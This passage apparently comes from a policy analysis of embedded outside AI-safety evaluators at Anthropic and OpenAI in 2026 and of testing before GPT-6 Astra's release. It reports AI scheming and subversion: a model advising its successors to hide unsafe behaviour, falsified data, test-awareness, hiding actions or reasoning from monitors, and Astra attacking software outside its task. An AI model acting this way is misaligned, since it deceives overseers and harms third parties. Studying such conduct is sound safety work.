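Evaluators could still persuade Anthropic to change a training run. If one noticed in the second week of a reinforcement learning run that a badly designed task was rewarding the model for cheating, Anthropic would probably want to fix the task, since the repair would take little effort and a model that cheats is a worse product. Anthropic's response would be harder to predict if the evaluator concluded that the whole run should wait three months for better safeguards. Anthropic could lose its market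 position by agreeing, and the pledge does not require it to agree.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic developed the comparison in October, arguing that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators put examiners inside to catch dangerous risk-taking before it harms the public. The company conceded the parallel was imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

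The largest difference is legal power. US federal law entitles examiners of national banks to inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and makes obstructing an examination a crime. The examiners' agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its executives.

Bank regulators can also limit a bank's size. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and risk management. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in 2025. The equivalent for an AI company would be a cap on its compute until a public authority was satisfied with its safety practices.

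Anthropic's evaluators have no such authority behind them. They see what the company has agreed to show them, they cannot compel anyone to answer, and no agency is in place to turn their findings into orders. Anthropic also selected its own evaluators, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

In one respect the evaluators are better placed. Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, while some of Anthropic's evaluators may publish their findings. (Legal powers are also of limited use if supervisors are slow to use them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.)

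The small number of evaluators is another weakness. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that Anthropic's own comparison to bank examiners works against it. Large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of examined process behind them. Anthropic has six people from METR, who must read an employee's share of risk reviews, training documents and incident reports while designing their own evaluations. Krell prefers this arrangement to none, but he expects that something will go unreviewed and suggests treating it as a pilot. His caution seems right, because if the six find nothing, it may only mean that they had no time to look in the right place.

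### Accenture, the first evaluator

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after the essay. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty's tasks include attacking the models to expose their flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, which is very large for a field where METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. But the $1 billion is an expectation, not a contractual minimum, and it is for capacity in general, so it gives little indication of how many people will work inside Anthropic or for how long.

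The terms were also unfinished. Anthropic said in its announcement that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company as saying the details were "still being worked out". The partnership is not exclusive. Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, and Accenture planned to do similar work for other AI developers.

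Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a partnership to sell Claude-based services to large firms, which included training about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in the good reputation of the models that Faculty is evaluating.

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter asking for evaluators who were "meaningfully independent". They set three minimum conditions, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports:

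- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with them.
- It should not accept payment or any other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture seems to meet the first condition. Direct payment does not breach the third, as long as Accenture gets the same fee whatever Faculty finds. The second condition is the problem, because a partnership that trains 30,000 people is hard to call insignificant. The letter, which later gathered more than 200 signatures, also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

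On payment, Anthropic says the work is too important and urgent to wait for a better system. It agrees that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", and says it will use different funding arrangements with different evaluators until then. Pooled funding would help by letting an evaluator criticise Anthropic without risking its fee. It would only partly address the letter's concerns, because Accenture would still have other business with the company.

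In October, Anthropic published four requirements for evaluators of its frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. Clubic reports that, to be independent, evaluators cannot hold a stake in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, so it might meet that requirement but still fail the test in the open letter.

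### METR moves in

METR was the first organisation to get the access that Amodei had described. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

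The evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The first two exclusions are unlikely to hide much about whether a model is dangerous, but excluding the architecture might, since an unusual design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but according to Clubic, the company generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

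The right to publish took some negotiation. In his essay, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed people who told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies worried that embedded staff might carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators, which might well make other employees less candid with the evaluators.

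The talks with Anthropic had reportedly changed by 8 October. The company told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. Anthropic reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides built a working relationship. On 14 October METR proposed minimum terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any redactions or limits on access.

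The next day Anthropic announced a system with three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrowly scoped investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

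Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator to have reached the top tier. CNA reports that Anthropic's other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture, which Anthropic pays and announced first, therefore had less access and less freedom than METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic does not pay. SecureBio, in the first tier, had published a pilot review of an earlier risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio broader rights afterwards. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

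Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. This is a considerable concession, because METR could publicly object if Anthropic used a redaction to hide something embarrassing.

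The redactions matter for compute because, according to Infobae, Anthropic treats details of its compute and training as commercially sensitive. METR might therefore learn how large a training run was but not be free to publish the figure. It could still report that Anthropic had stayed below an agreed ceiling without disclosing the run's size. The public would then have to trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence would matter more.

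David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has criticised METR's ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, repeats a *New York Post* report that Amodei's former housemate and colleague Paul Christiano led the organisation from which METR grew. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to use its own money for the Anthropic pilot. METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that it accepts free use of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The personal ties are a reason for METR to show its evidence, but they seem a weaker conflict of interest than Accenture's, because METR does not sell Anthropic's products.

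### Delivery by December

METR's inquiry into Anthropic's own security incidents began before the embedded team moved in. According to The Blaze, Anthropic announced in roughly the week before the essay that METR would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems, and left METR free to continue for "as much time as it deems necessary". Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended in early November. METR's list of updates up to 5 November includes no report on the four incidents, but it also omits METR's published investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so it is weak evidence that no report had been published.

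METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. The first, on 20 October, covered the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, and the second, on 5 November, covered the risks from automated research and development. Both could influence the next risk report, but they came too late to influence what Anthropic did in August. METR had also reviewed earlier Anthropic reports before it had a desk at the company, and in March one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The reviews are therefore weak evidence of what employee-like access adds. Better evidence would be a finding made inside a training run that led Anthropic to change that run.

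In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He now wanted legislation to include them, along with limits on recursive self-improvement and other rules.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator thezvi called the original pledge an excellent commitment but judged in December that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He thought the companies were doing good things by letting evaluators in, but were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. METR's terms partly support this, since an Anthropic employee who studies alignment risk presumably does not need special approval to learn about the model's architecture.

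## OpenAI's matching pledge and its contracts with four evaluators

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would "do the same" and give outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI thus took on the same duties to outsiders as Anthropic and, like Anthropic, kept control over its training and release decisions.

Two months later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that specialises in interpretability (the study of how a model works internally). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord but, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's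 promise.

The agreements are pilots, and each has its own terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | How long | What it can publish | Link to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice | Agreed models, checkpoints, training data and records; approved staff | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports, after redactions | None announced |
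| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Samples of checkpoints, task attempts and monitoring records from that run | A first phase covering one run | Findings, after redactions | None announced |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Six weeks, then about eight more planned for early 2027 | Findings, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI | The 2027 work would study how test results inform releases |
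| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | No fixed term announced | Lessons as the work progresses | OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to improve safety |

OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). METR and Transluce take no fee, but they may accept credits for computing or for using OpenAI's models.

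### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research had set out its questions six weeks earlier in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Because people use "scheming" to mean several things, Apollo narrowed it to subversion, meaning a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has already found something close to this in GPT-5.6 Sol, which began during training to leave instructions advising future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

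Apollo argued that a developer must be able to make four claims if it is to continue developing frontier models safely:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
3. The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

The OpenAI pilot takes up these questions, which need different kinds of evidence. To check the training claim, Apollo has to look at tasks and rewards. In an RL run, a grader scores each of the model's attempts. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions as training went on. If a grader gave full marks to a model that had switched off a monitoring tool, the run would teach subversion without anyone intending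 it. To check the claim about internal use, Apollo needs logs of what the model did in OpenAI's own work. It also needs to know whether the monitors would have caught bad behaviour, since a clean log is reassuring only if they would have.

OpenAI agreed to supply much of this evidence. Apollo can examine relevant code and datasets, see the results of RL runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and query intermediate checkpoints. It also gets records of how OpenAI intervened in training. This access is close to the training-run assessment Apollo asked for in July, and well beyond what outsiders usually get before a launch.

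Access also has considerable limits. It covers only the claims, models and periods that the two sides have agreed. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, though it promised not to withhold data merely because they were unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest candidates.

Apollo Research had wanted more, and in September its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for "employee-equivalent access", partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model. An employee who saw something odd in one training run could check the previous model for it, but Apollo's team would have to negotiate for permission.

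### METR and the largest RL run

METR had also asked for a wider assessment than it got. According to Mother Jones, its October proposal set out a method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment in which outsiders would run their own experiments. It also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave the Hugging Face attack as its example. In a footnote to the November announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

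The first phase covers only OpenAI's largest RL run to date. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can repeat and refine its searches and experiments. It may sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and flags raised by OpenAI's monitors. For instance, METR could pick out attempts in which the model's score jumped suspiciously, read what the model did, and test whether later checkpoints did it more often.

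If METR can examine only one run, the largest is a sensible choice, because it is likely to contain some of the most capable behaviour. But the review would not cover a smaller run in which a faulty task taught a model to cheat, so a good result would be weak evidence about OpenAI's training in general. The words "to date" suggest the run had at least begun by November. If it had already finished, METR's findings could affect the next run but not that one.

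OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second METR assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor its models for bad behaviour. OpenAI intends it to be broader than an earlier monitoring exercise in July and August, but OpenAI and METR had not settled its scope when the pilots were announced.

### Transluce checks the tests, Goodfire helps with training

Transluce's job is to judge the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such tests for the company's GPT-6.2 models. The tests check whether agents get around explicit restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Tests can fall short on coverage if they omit a kind of misbehaviour, and on quality if the model can tell that the situation is artificial.

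The effect of the second problem is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. The tests still had some value, since models that scored better also tended to behave better in real use. Transluce could usefully check such claims, because OpenAI otherwise designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results alone.

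Transluce will also see documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its follow-on work is the only part of the four agreements that deals directly with release dates. OpenAI and Transluce intend to spend about eight weeks in early 2027 on a broader assessment that includes information on how test results inform release decisions. An evaluator with that information might discover that OpenAI had released a model after it failed an important test. But Transluce would study the decisions without taking part in them, and the follow-on is so far only a shared intention.

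Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will use the lab's own platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of undesired behaviour and improve alignment. OpenAI says the work is mainly for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. He also cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

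Goodfire may well affect training more than the other three evaluators, because its findings go straight to the people running the training. If its tools show that a model is learning to deceive, an engineer could change the task the same day. That would be valuable, but OpenAI could get the same help by hiring interpretability researchers. The public gains an independent check only if Goodfire also reports what it found and what OpenAI did about it.

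### What an evaluator may publish

OpenAI said assessors could publish their findings after it had redacted confidential information. Apollo has given the most detailed account of its publication terms, two of which affect what readers will learn.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

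Suppose Apollo finds, in training records it is allowed to inspect, 40 tasks on which the model scored higher after switching off a monitoring tool. Apollo can publish the conclusion that training rewarded subversion. If OpenAI has the task descriptions removed as confidential, Apollo can warn readers that they cannot check the evidence themselves.

An approved engineer might tell Apollo that an earlier model did the same thing, and that managers knew and continued training. Apollo could not look up the records, because the earlier model is outside the agreed scope. If OpenAI then declined to attest to the engineer's account, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer said, so the public would not learn that managers had continued training despite a warning.

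The attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, because an engineer may misremember or know only half the story, but it restricts findings about decisions the most. A training run leaves a large technical record, while the evidence of a decision to continue one may be mainly in conversations and internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

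Even so, these terms improve on the July and August exercise, in which METR and the safety nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo has the right to describe the restrictions placed on it, which it calls "meta-transparency", so readers can at least know that something is missing.

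### No power to stop a run or a release

None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop or delay an RL run or a release, or requires OpenAI to respond to an evaluator's findings. The contracts could contain stronger provisions than the announcements describe, but an evaluator that had won a veto would have had good reason to mention it, especially while critics were calling the terms weak.

Apollo argued in October that developers need to be able to make its four claims to continue safely. If OpenAI wrote that argument into its rules, a failed claim would halt further development. The pilot uses the same four claims but attaches no consequence to failing one.

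OpenAI said that the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will have access to the full reports and can talk to the evaluators directly. The company announced in 2024 that this committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. An evaluator's unredacted warning could therefore lead to a delay if the committee found it convincing. But the evaluator cannot make the committee act, and the public might never learn that the committee had declined to.

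Findings about monitoring could have a less visible effect. During RL runs, OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour, and it says these signals inform decisions about whether to continue or modify training. If METR showed that the monitors missed a whole class of behaviour, OpenAI would have reason to distrust the signals and perhaps to pause a run until it had fixed the monitors, though that decision too would be OpenAI's.

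The summer exercise gives some idea of how the company responds. METR and Redwood found flaws including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. This is encouraging, though patching a monitor is a much smaller burden than suspending a large training run.

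The timetable also limits the pilots' influence. Apollo did not say when its work would begin. Even if it had started on the day of the announcement, four months of work would have lasted until mid-March 2027. The published terms do not call for OpenAI to delay a training run or launch until then.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI's relations with its own safety staff had made outsiders suspicious before the agreements appeared. In October the company dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators in that investigation. Two of the three linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. According to thezvi's summary, OpenAI said the researchers had in some way shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

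Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who helps an investigation in good faith may still break a confidentiality rule, and a company may enforce such a rule more eagerly when the information is embarrassing. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what each researcher shared.

Whatever the answer, other employees who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs after working with outsiders will probably be careful about what they tell the next group. The November rules reinforce that caution. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts an Apollo assessor, the assessor must involve the company before they have a substantive conversation, so an engineer with a complaint about a manager is unlikely to approach one.

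All three researchers objected to the November terms. Mikita Balesni said that during his last week at OpenAI, he watched outside auditors negotiate with the company for small improvements in access. Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly, and said that embedded auditing would fail if companies hired auditors for a specific job.

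The published terms support much of the dismissed researchers' criticism, though the researchers have an obvious grievance. OpenAI had promised the same access an employee has, and few employees could do their work if they needed approval to speak to each colleague. The researchers are also right that this structure would make it easy for OpenAI to keep something hidden, whether or not it intends to.

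### The case for starting small

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila defended the arrangements by saying that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. Assessors may ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and they can request an official statement about something they learned informally.

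Confidentiality is a problem because METR was already working inside Anthropic when OpenAI signed its agreement. A company that allowed unlimited access and then lost a valuable method to a rival might never allow such access again.

Narrow questions may also be more practical. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Six people from Apollo might produce only a shallow survey if they had access to everything at OpenAI, but they would have a chance of reaching a firm answer if they examined four well-defined claims.

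These arguments justify limiting an evaluation's scope, but not letting OpenAI control it. A financial auditor examines only a sample of a firm's transactions, and the audit would be much less useful if the firm chose the sample. METR's terms are better than they first appear, because although OpenAI chose the run, METR decides what to look for within it. It would be better still if evaluators could choose the run, or extend their inquiry beyond it when the evidence gave them reason to.

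Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, called the scope of METR's assessment extremely narrow. He still considered the four collaborations reasonable in themselves, and good if OpenAI treats them as a first step towards evaluations with better scope and permissions. Thezvi largely agreed, and credited OpenAI with choosing credible partners without being forced to. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure.

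This seems the fairest reading of the November agreements. They give outsiders a view of training that very few had before, and the resulting reports could be good. Whether the agreements are a first step depends on what OpenAI offers when the pilots end. The first sign of how it would handle a disagreement came within three weeks.

### The quarrel over Apollo's scope

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

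An OpenAI technical employee replied more specifically, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). He said the "part" was the complete training run of a frontier model he called GPT-Next. If that is correct, Meinke's description understates the offer.

It would still not be enough for the assessment that Apollo and OpenAI had announced. Records from one model's training could show whether that training rewarded subversion, but only records of internal use could show whether a model had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using it. Nightingale also wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November and insufficient to assess the agreed claims. Chen's word "initial" may mean that OpenAI intended to provide the rest later.

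Meinke's complaint has some credibility because OpenAI is paying Apollo, which gave Apollo a financial reason to keep quiet. He could make it because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its restrictions in public. OpenAI's head of research replied publicly, but Apollo and the company were still negotiating over access when Faisal's report appeared on 5 December.

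## Outside tests and release dates: GPT-6 Astra and other launches of 2026

Embedded evaluators started work too late to affect most of the year's launches, so the evidence on release dates comes from pre-deployment testing. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, and soon afterward the model was unavailable for roughly 18 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, after METR assessed it. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its own cybersecurity threshold, released it in September, and then shelved the follow-up, GPT-6.1 Astra. There is no good evidence that an outside tester's finding changed the date in any of these cases, or that a company waited to give a tester more time.

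### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers of GPT-4 had six months before its release in 2023, while some testers of o3, a later reasoning model, had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

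Testing time had not recovered by 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research had three days with the model, but only two with high-volume access to a version with a visible chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. UK AISI also reported that a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis of how easily people could monitor Astra. It could not complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent, so it knew less about whether Astra could evade monitoring in practice.

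Other testers had better access. Irregular, a security company that measures what models can do in cyberattacks, acknowledged in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI had allowed a deep evaluation. OpenAI had a practical reason to allow this, because its own rules made Astra's cyber abilities central to the release decision. No published rule made the release depend on Apollo's findings.

Evaluators can also do more in a day than they could in 2023, because they can now run thousands of tests at once. Apollo ran one of its scenarios 30,000 times. But understanding a result is much harder to speed up. If a model behaves well, researchers need to find out whether it recognised the test, build a more convincing version and try again, and three days leaves little time for that.

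### How OpenAI's own threshold delayed Astra

On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level of cyber capability. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for Critical models during development, so even this possibility led OpenAI to encrypt Astra's checkpoints, monitor every use of the model with tools, and require new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet these requirements.

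OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said that over the previous several weeks "we have delayed parts of Astra's development and release" to strengthen and test its protections, which it now considered sufficient. OpenAI had also halted some training runs after the Hugging Face attack. The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. By the following week the model was available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and OpenAI's API, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

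OpenAI also restricted what the released model would do. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a security flaw was exploitable under its ordinary safeguards, and 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. The Critical rating therefore had a lasting effect on what most customers could do with Astra. The delay lasted only weeks, though its exact length is unknown because OpenAI did not give the original launch date.

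OpenAI's own threshold best explains the delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also attributes the slower release to OpenAI's assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. That assessment relied heavily on internal experts, who watched Astra break into a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system without human guidance.

Irregular's results were less alarming. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns attacks on hardened systems, so Irregular's results alone would probably not have earned Astra that rating.

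Other causes may have contributed to the delay. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) names the US government among Astra's first testers. The June executive order envisaged a government review of up to 30 days, but such a review could have taken place during the same weeks without adding to the delay. OpenAI did not attribute the delay to officials. It spent some of the time on engineering, including a system that monitors the released model for misaligned behaviour, but the Critical rating was one of the main reasons it needed that work.

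A gate therefore did delay Astra's release, but OpenAI designed it and decided when the model could pass. Outside testers supplied evidence but had no vote. As usual under the framework, OpenAI's leadership made the final decision, this time with the help of a confidential internal report on the safeguards.

Apollo had only three days for testing, even though the launch was delayed for several weeks. One likely reason is that Apollo tested a near-final version, which may not have existed until shortly before the launch. To give Apollo longer with that version, OpenAI would have had to hold back a model it already considered ready.

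### Could the testers judge whether Astra was safe?

In a podcast episode for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Rodriguez (2026) claimed that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. This fairly summarizes Apollo's position on one kind of risk, but it overstates the position of the testers as a whole.

Apollo put Astra through six scenarios that could lead a model to deceive people or sabotage their work. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in a further 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or withheld a correction.

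These figures look like a great improvement on Sol, but Apollo did not think they showed one. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", and gave two reasons:

- It had only a short time to test the model.
- Astra often recognised that it was being tested. At the second-highest setting for reasoning effort, it mentioned this in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent.

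Apollo had warned in May that models may behave better when they notice they are being tested. More time would have helped Apollo build more realistic scenarios, although Astra might have recognised those as tests too.

Apollo's conclusion is narrower than Rodriguez's version. It concerns what Apollo's tests could show about deception and sabotage, and those tests did not establish that Astra was misaligned either. Other testers reached firmer conclusions about other risks. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9 per cent of the biological requests it was meant to refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

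UK AISI came closest to Apollo's position. It estimated that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with problems that take under four minutes for Sol. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its written reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent. Both abilities could help a model evade monitoring, but UK AISI had not tested whether Astra could do so and made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

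Rodriguez also says that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI did find this, in a test in which the model was instructed to attack a planted target. A monitor given only the reasoning missed some of the attacks, but one also given the model's actions caught them all. The result is therefore less worrying for obvious attacks than for subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, where the actions may look like honest mistakes.

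Rodriguez is right that OpenAI went ahead with the launch despite Apollo's conclusion. OpenAI published the conclusion in the system card, and its log of later changes lists no revision to Apollo's results, so the company presumably knew of those results at launch.

### OpenAI's reasons for going ahead

OpenAI did not dispute Apollo's conclusion in the system card. Its case for release relied mainly on its own alignment tests, especially a simulation that used 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. OpenAI then removed the tasks on which either model had said it suspected it was being tested, and Astra still had fewer flags by a similar margin.

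That was a sensible check, but it could only remove suspicions that the models had written down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A model that writes down less of its reasoning may also write down fewer of its suspicions.

On 9 September, six days after the launch, the company added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures did not establish that the model would be reliable in other settings. Apollo had said something similar about its own tests. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) had meanwhile reported that safety experts were concerned about how little of Astra's thinking researchers could see. None of this seems to have slowed the rollout.

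OpenAI said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned. The system card gives no figure for this limit, so nobody outside the company could tell when a model had reached it. If OpenAI stated the limit, it could become a condition that future models must meet.

### A test that ranked Astra below its predecessor

The most troubling outside result came from UK AISI, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, and previous attempts at the challenge had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated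 reply.

This result was also hard to interpret, because Astra often considered that the environment might be fake and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in it. If Astra attacks only when it knows that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of danger. UK AISI pointed out that models from other companies had wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before causing real incidents, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is only limited reassurance. The institute was still running follow-up experiments on this question when OpenAI described the results.

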